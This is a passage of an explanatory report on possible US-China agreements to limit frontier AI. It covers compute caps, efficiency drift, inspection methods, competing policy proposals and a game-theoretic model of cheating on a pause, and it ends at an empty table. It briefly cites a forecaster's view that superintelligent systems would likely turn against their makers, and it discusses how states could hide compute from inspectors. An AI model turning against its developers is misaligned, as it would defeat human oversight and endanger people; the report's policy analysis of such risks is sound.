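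However, perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's own graph shows GPT-5.2 at about the same level as GPT-4, although nearly three years separate them. thezvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. An agreement in 2023 that froze perplexity at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

Rivals would also struggle to compare their figures. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the per-token average, and train on different mixtures of data. Calculating the score per character would correct for the different tokens but not for the different data. OpenAI measures perplexity on a snapshot of its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. Two governments would need a common test text that neither had trained on, and each would have to believe that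 the other had never seen it.

### Why compute is the usual proxy

Proposals for an AI agreement usually limit compute rather than capability. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and developers gather them in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Chips, like tanks and missile silos, are easier to count than the strength they produce. Compute also drives capability. Each further step in capability has taken several times more compute, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

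A limit on the number of chips a state owns would need a rule for weighting different types, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. If every chip counted the same, states would replace old chips with faster ones, just as limits on launchers encouraged the superpowers to put more warheads on each missile. The parties could count each type as a multiple of one standard chip. This would be simpler than the 1929 yardstick for comparing cruisers, since states can measure how many calculations a chip performs, though chips also differ in memory and in how well they work together.

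A ceiling on total compute would restrict the hospitals and businesses that use AI as well as the companies developing it. A limit on compute per training run is narrower, because states could build as many data centres as they like as long as no single run exceeds the cap. But training runs are harder to check than chips, and the cap becomes less restrictive over time.

### How a training cap drifts

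Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute like the one in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. He notes that AI would keep improving even if the cap were lower than the compute developers commonly use, because they would still find better data and better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields. If it grows by a factor g each year, a run at the cap after t years is worth

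effective compute = cap × g^t

measured in the compute that the same result would have needed when the agreement began.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 |

A gain of 3 times a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Over three years, those rates compound to gains of 147-fold and 6-fold. The estimate is based on how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, so it leaves out most of the later gains from post-training.

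Recent evidence suggests that the gains may now be larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic, an American AI company, from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that share. It also warned that the tests might exaggerate the improvement.

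This estimate is for one company's overall progress, not for algorithmic efficiency. But if a gain of 3 times a year came twice as fast, it would become 9 times a year. Six times a year is therefore a plausible figure for planning, although the evidence for it is much weaker than for 3.

The parties could lower the cap each year to offset these gains. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut the cap to less than 4 per cent of its original level within three years to keep effective compute constant. They would also have to forecast the rate of efficiency gains. If they cut the cap each year to a third of the previous year's level and efficiency rose 6 times a year, effective compute would still double every year. If efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would fall by 70 per cent in three years, and the parties would give up far more than they had agreed to.

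Limiting the compute available for research might slow the drift itself, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. A cap on the largest training run does not restrict smaller experiments. Methods also differ between states, and if one state's methods are twice as efficient as its rival's, equal caps allow it twice the effective compute.

### Counting research

Some recent proposals therefore target research directly. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) suggests that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit on research inputs depends on such audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored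 compute. He says he has medium confidence in this argument.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how companies might do this. Each company would log every job with the chip-hours, model and data it used. In their example, a limit cuts research on capabilities from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent, and serving customers then takes 51 per cent. They think their basic method is not robust enough against a company trying to cheat, but that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a limit of 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than allowed.

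Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company might improve a model's programming ability because customers pay for it, and that model will then help the company's researchers build the next one. Safety research can also make models more useful.

Inspections that measure the speed of research can also help a rival, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Anthropic had invited METR, which works for no rival. A government would probably be less open with inspectors whom a competing power had helped to choose.

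### What inspectors could establish

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. Counting chips is the easiest part of verification. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. This needs no new technology and need not reveal a company's code or data, though it would reveal how much compute a state has and where.

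Inspectors would need more access to confirm that the chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run. An operator could keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The parties could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but many groups could not efficiently train one model together. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

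A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained, so a run that needs 10 million could not have taken place there that month. But if efficiency triples within a year, a run that produces an equally capable model will need only about 3.3 million. The same quality of inspection could then no longer rule it out, so efficiency gains weaken verification as well as the cap.

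Inspectors could also confirm the results of a capability test. Secure hardware might let them run agreed tests on a rival's model without either side seeing the other's secrets, and confirm that the developer uses that model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, and they think testing methods are too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

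All of these checks apply to declared sites, so they cannot rule out hidden compute elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factories that make them instead of relying on searches for secret facilities. They would also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. They believe that many agreements could be verified if governments want it enough, but that most of the technical methods need years of development.

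### American and Chinese compute

The size of the gap between the United States and China depends on what is measured. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited by ChinaTalk. That would give the American companies 94 per cent of the combined total. The estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so negotiators would have to decide whether rented chips count towards the country where they are located or the country whose companies use them.

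National shares are less certain. Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had 15 per cent. Its survey covered no more than a fifth of the world's total, and both countries have built much more since.

The models themselves are much closer together. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. A ChinaTalk article would add two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of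 another developer's model. That would leave a lead close to Epoch AI's seven months, though the evidence on distillation is scarce. The ChinaTalk article suggests that Chinese companies gain still more by following closely, for example by buying training data months later at a much lower price.

A lag in months is also an unstable measure. If the American frontier is now moving twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a seven-month lag now covers about as much progress as a fourteen-month lag did then.

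## Would the leader and the follower in AI accept the same limit?

People who have proposed limits on AI disagree about whether a limit should preserve, shrink or end the American lead over China. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress want the United States to widen its lead before it negotiates. Researchers at MIRI want one cap for every country, and the AI Futures Project wants to let other countries catch up. Two academics, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, want Washington to bargain with its power to hold China back. Neither the United States nor China has adopted any of these plans.

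### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. The company wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and punish those that train models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks China cannot replace American chips soon. It cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

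Anthropic wants a wider gap in AI between the United States and China first, and safety talks afterwards. Its plan uses none of the rules for balancing forces, such as a common ceiling, a fixed ratio or a freeze. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for repression and military advantage. It also expects that in a close race, companies would release models without enough testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It thinks a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

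A lead also lets the leader slow down alone for a while. If the leader halves its pace and the follower keeps going at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, so a seven-month lead, about the size of America's today, lasts fourteen months. If the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, it will slow down too, and the lead will last longer.

| Lead at the start | Time until the follower draws level, at full pace | Time until it draws level, at three-quarters pace |
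|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead, both to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. It would be hard to use the same lead for both, because once Washington had used it up by slowing down, it would have none left to bargain with.

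Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are less sure than Anthropic's chief executive that anyone needs to slow down yet. The institute proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, policy would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues also want to speed up work on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. One of their tests for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious countries.

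Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and greater international cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

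China would have reason to object even if both countries slowed down by the same proportion, because the follower would spend longer in second place. If each halved its pace, China would trail by the same amount of progress as before, but it would need fourteen months instead of seven to reach where the United States is today. If Washington tightened its chip controls as well, China would slow down more than the United States.

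The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, said his real aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already questioned Anthropic's motives. It pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before a June report that, on the centre's reading, called for a slowdown or pause. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls it recommends. This does not make its arguments wrong, but it gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss them.

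Anthropic only partly addresses the follower's worries. It supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and says its concern is with authoritarian governments, not the Chinese people. But it also says democracies need an American lead to obtain "favorable terms", so it expects an unequal bargain.

The naval treaty of 1922 gives some support to bargaining from strength, because Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States, which could have outbuilt it. But the American government was also ready to stop building at the time. A government two years ahead in AI, with companies eager to spend, might see little reason to sign anything. In the future that Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028 and there is no agreed limit.

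### One cap for every country

MIRI's researchers want to stop the AI race where it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents their draft treaty, which aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely. They think that could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

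The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The number of chips determines how quickly a developer reaches these thresholds. If each chip performs 10^15 calculations a second in training, roughly what an H100 can manage, the times are:

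| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

A group of 16 hidden chips would therefore need about two years to break the ban, although it could pass the monitoring threshold in a week. The table also shows that a company with 100,000 chips could reach the ban's limit in an afternoon, so adding more chips would not help it train a better model. America, the leader, could still use its advantage in compute to serve more users and run more experiments, but no longer to train the largest model.

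The plan would set the same cap on new training for every country and let each keep using the AI it already has, which comes close to freezing existing models in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A new model could use at most about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, or a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B. The draft also restricts research into AI algorithms, to keep better methods from weakening the cap. The parties could change the thresholds later.

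The proposed agreement is meant to bind every state. Its authors estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and others might join later. The coalition could press states that stayed out of the agreement with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

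Other countries could object that Washington and Beijing would set rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues answer that a body with few members can change the rules quickly. They expect other governments to join once they understand the risks, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure.

Washington would object more strongly than Beijing. The paper concedes that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", could leak sensitive information through inspections, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. China would also have to admit inspectors, and it would give up the chance to overtake the United States. Its best models would stay slightly behind the American ones unless developers working at or below the cap closed the gap.

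Their reply depends on what a government compares the treaty with. They think racing to superintelligence is likely to end in human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance would be unacceptable, so any lead that a government gives up is worth less than the danger it avoids. This should persuade a government that shares their estimate, but one that expects to control its AI systems would compare the treaty with winning the race and see mainly what it gives up. They hope that some governments will support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing misuse or avoiding a military crisis. They admit that the treaty does not yet have the political will behind it and suggest introducing it in stages.

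### Letting others catch up

The AI Futures Project accepts from the start that the leader will lose its lead. In Plan A, the central scenario of its *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world reach the frontier. The group calls Plan A mainly a recommendation and does not predict that it will happen.

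Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, explained the plan in a podcast interview recorded in July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He wants governments to buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal fails. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. In the scenario, governments pause AI progress in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts.

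Plan A would let the follower improve until it reaches the leader, while the leader improves more slowly than it could. Some naval and missile ceilings also let the weaker side catch up, but under Plan A the leader would help the follower do so by publishing its methods. If both were equally open, the leader would give up more because it has more secrets to reveal.

Compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal failed, the race that followed would be much faster than one today. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties, if the deal collapses, to destroy the data centres they built after signing it. The scenario's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute at the start and the follower has 20, and they grow to 1,000 and 600. If the deal fails and both destroy everything new, they return to 100 and 20.

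Each side could object to those terms. The follower's compute would fall from 60 per cent of the leader's to 20 per cent, so the follower would lose more if the agreement collapsed and might suspect the leader of wanting that. The leader would regain its advantage in compute but not in methods, because nobody can unpublish research. Kokotajlo allows that perhaps not all of the progress should be reversible. The parties would also have to ensure that the chips were destroyed just when they trusted each other least, and a state that expected to be attacked would have good reason to keep its chips.

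American companies and a government that wants to win the race would be the main opponents of openness. Supporters of openness answer that the winner would probably not lead by much and would not use its lead to slow down for safety. They also argue that a lead endangers the country that has it. A company or president in control of the only superintelligent systems could take power at home, and Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions such systems would more likely than not turn against their makers.

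He compares the plan with the Soviet-American work on nuclear non-proliferation, in which a power that was ahead restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks their wartime cooperation is a closer match, when hundreds of officials were in constant contact although neither government trusted the other. Washington and Moscow cooperated because they were fighting the same enemy. Plan A would need both governments to see uncontrolled AI as a threat of that kind.

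The project's estimates suggest that checking would be cheap. About 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. The project doubts that a secret effort with smuggled chips could keep up with open ones. Even so, it puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. If they did, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

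He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One option is to reserve 80 per cent of compute for customers and allow 20 per cent for research. He argues that China relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, a seven-month lead would last closer to 28 months than to 14, the figures in the last two columns of the table on leads. But there is little evidence for this dependence.

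### Trading pressure for a joint limit

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China, the follower, to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that, to get a deal that limits both countries, Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling", meaning action to hold back China's AI development, most obviously through chip controls.

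Their condition excludes a permanent fixed ratio below parity, and also a freeze, which would keep China behind without stating a ratio. It allows a common ceiling, and it may also allow an unequal limit that expires, since it includes the word "permanently". The Soviet-American launcher limits of 1972 were unequal but had a term of only five years. A schedule that raised China's limit to the American one over several years would set a date for parity and let the United States stay ahead until then.

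Throttling would work by making the alternative to a deal worse, because a state may sign an unequal agreement if it expects a larger gap without one. But a state that signs under pressure may leave when the pressure weakens. Goldstein and Salib partly answer this problem, because they would use pressure to obtain a limit that binds both sides rather than an inferior rank for China.

The threat is useful in a bargain only if Washington is willing to withdraw it. In the nuclear talks, Washington did not always trade away the weapons it had developed to bargain with. American officials now describe chip controls as a defence against Chinese AI, and a government rarely gives up something it believes protects it.

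China may also come to need American chips less. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while trying to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which would leave Washington time to use its leverage.

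### What the two governments say about limits

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its AI development. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the American executives' calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". Guo rejected the argument for a slowdown but did not say whether China would accept a limit that bound the United States equally.

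Beijing recognises some of the same dangers. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator has issued a safety framework warning that AI might develop beyond people's ability to control it. But senior executives in Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for slower development.

On the same day as Guo's remarks, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told him that the United States had to beat China. He called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying after the November summit that "whoever wins SI wins". The Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, not only the superhuman systems that MIRI's treaty would prevent.

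Trump's words suggest that he values a lead for its own sake, which would make parity harder for him to accept than if he only feared falling behind. Bessent gave a more defensive reason, saying that the United States "must stay ahead" because its companies' models were the best defence against cyberattacks that used Chinese ones. A common ceiling would not meet his demand either, but Washington could perhaps address his concern with better defences or an agreement on cyberattacks.

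Frudd reports that Trump said he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, however, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the gap between the United States and China makes talks harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A follower that believes this will expect to lose more from a freeze than the leader intends, while a leader that doubts the follower can catch up will think the same freeze generous.

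### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official statements. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither passage mentions a cap or a slowdown.

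In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. It thought they could begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

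In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had quantified this in trade, planning tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. For AI, he mentioned exchanging methods of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not propose a balance of compute or capability, and he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

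Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that China can obtain, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In May, Anthropic had asked for the limits on rented chips. So Washington had widened its advantage in compute just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and it did not offer to trade the controls away.

The main result on AI was an understanding about military decisions. Bessent said on television the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement issued after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work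 together to keep AI "under human control". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A rule about conduct avoids much of the worry about relative gains. It applies equally to both countries, whatever their models can do, and neither has to give up chips or reveal its methods. Bessent similarly said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

Compliance would be harder to check than with a limit on chips, because an inspector who finds a person in the chain of command cannot easily tell whether that person made the decision or only approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government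 has explained how the understanding will work, and it is still unclear which actions count as "major".

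## Would equal capability make an AI agreement harder to keep?

China is more likely to sign an AI agreement that lets it reach parity than one that keeps it in second place, but parity might make the agreement harder to keep. The danger is a breakout, in which one side breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, fast enough to gain an advantage before the other can respond. The other side's response window is the time it has to act before a breakout becomes decisive. A country with a lead has some protection because a rival that cheats must first catch up, whereas between equals the country that cheats moves ahead at once.

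In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines that a leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. Gan then estimates how long both would find it worthwhile to comply.

### How a follower catches up

Without a pause, the leader's progress depends on its compute and on how good its AI already is:

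leader's speed = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is the leader's capability, K is its compute, and x is the share of compute it spends on capability research. φ(F) is the progress a given research effort yields at that capability. φ(F) rises tenfold over the period Gan studies, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because of the square root, a country has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed of progress.

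The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed of about a and grows with its compute (at the rate γ) and its capability, F_B. The second is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader's advances. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month (10.6 per cent in the main example) and stops when the two are level.

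A leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes. Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.8 through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, diffusion gives it only 0.4 units a month, and near the end almost nothing, so it needs 12 months. Gan's follower, which starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, also takes 12 months to catch a halted leader.

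During a joint pause the gap in capability stays the same, but Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do its research faster. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it starts after two years of compliance.

### What monitoring has to achieve

To work out whether a country would cheat, Gan gives it a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the technology, and subtracts the cost of developing AI or of waiting:

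| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | half | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not answer | 20% | all | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | half | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| The rival advances and it waits | 20% | none | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own research, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Compliance is worth 2.5, so cheating is no longer the better choice once the chance of discovery within the response window reaches about 32 per cent.

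Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Let m be the number of times a month, on average, that inspectors would find evidence against a cheating country, and let w be the response window in months. Both countries will cooperate only if

0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating. The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat and is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is a country's gain from cheating successfully and 1.5 is its gain from cooperating, both compared with racing. The right side is the most monitoring either country will accept, given that 1.5 gain and a loss of 27 for each unit of m. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months, so no agreement is possible if the window is shorter.

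| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation holds until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, a pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement.

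The date also falls, from 18.9 to 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation. It falls by the same amount if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

### How much rests on assumption

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that the follower always takes 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader.

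Other plausible inputs change the dates a lot. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, twice the figure used in the payoffs. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer waiting to racing, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

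The largest assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage by catching up with a paused leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. The response window therefore matters only if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to attack its rival's computer networks.

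Gan's model leaves out false alarms, repeated renewals of the agreement, and governments' decisions about how many chips to build. It counts only the resources used for monitoring, so it also omits the danger that inspections help a rival's army, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Repeated renewals might make an agreement easier to keep, while false alarms would probably make it harder.

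### What changes when the rivals are closer

Gan then makes the two countries more alike, first in compute and then in capability as well:

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, own research at 13% of the leader's speed (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Same lag, own research at 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Same lag, own research at 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
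| Same lag, the leader's compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | never |
| Equal in both, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |
| Equal in both, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in both, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with the leader's compute closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months because it repeats the leader's progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for the two to reach an agreement.

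China may already be closer to the second row than to the first. In the main example, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. If the Institute for Progress is right about the 16-fold gap, China's leading companies have about 6 per cent as much compute as America's. By the square-root rule, Chinese research would then run at a quarter of American speed, and cooperation would last about eight months.

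Equal capability is less clearly a problem than equal compute. In the model, a follower's breakout counts as decisive as soon as it draws level, while an equal country must gain a lead of a certain length. If a 12-month lead is decisive both for an equal country and for the leader in the main example, the leader's temptation to cheat ends cooperation at month 12.4, the same date as for two equal countries. If only an 18-month lead is decisive, the equal pair cooperates for longer than the unequal one. So in this model, an agreement is hardest to keep between a leader and a follower that has nearly as much compute but is still behind in capability.

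### Why parity could steady an agreement

Unequal capability gives both sides reasons to act early. A leader whose rival is catching up may want to use its advantage while it lasts. A follower may fear that the gap will become permanent, since AI can speed up its own development. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states with strong armies but weak AI may feel pressure to use their military advantage before they lose it. Two equal states under equal limits have less reason to hurry, because neither expects to fall behind.

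Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, thought that arms control should aim for forces with less need to strike quickly and less to gain from a sudden attack. Equal numbers of weapons do not guarantee either, as the silo-based missiles of the Cold War showed.

Gan's model gives another argument for parity. Its main example assumes that the two countries would split control evenly if they raced. If the leader could expect 55 per cent, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to gamble on a breakout, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would end at month 2.9. A real lead would probably both lengthen the response window and tilt the expected split, which would have opposite effects on cooperation, but Gan does not connect the two.

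Parity at a high level also makes a given amount of cheating less useful. Schelling, who went on to write a book on arms control with Morton Halperin, showed this with missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. The table follows from his figures if the attacker fires everything and spreads its shots evenly:

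| Missiles allowed to each side | Survivors if the attacker obeys the limit | Survivors if it hides 100 extra | Extra missiles needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
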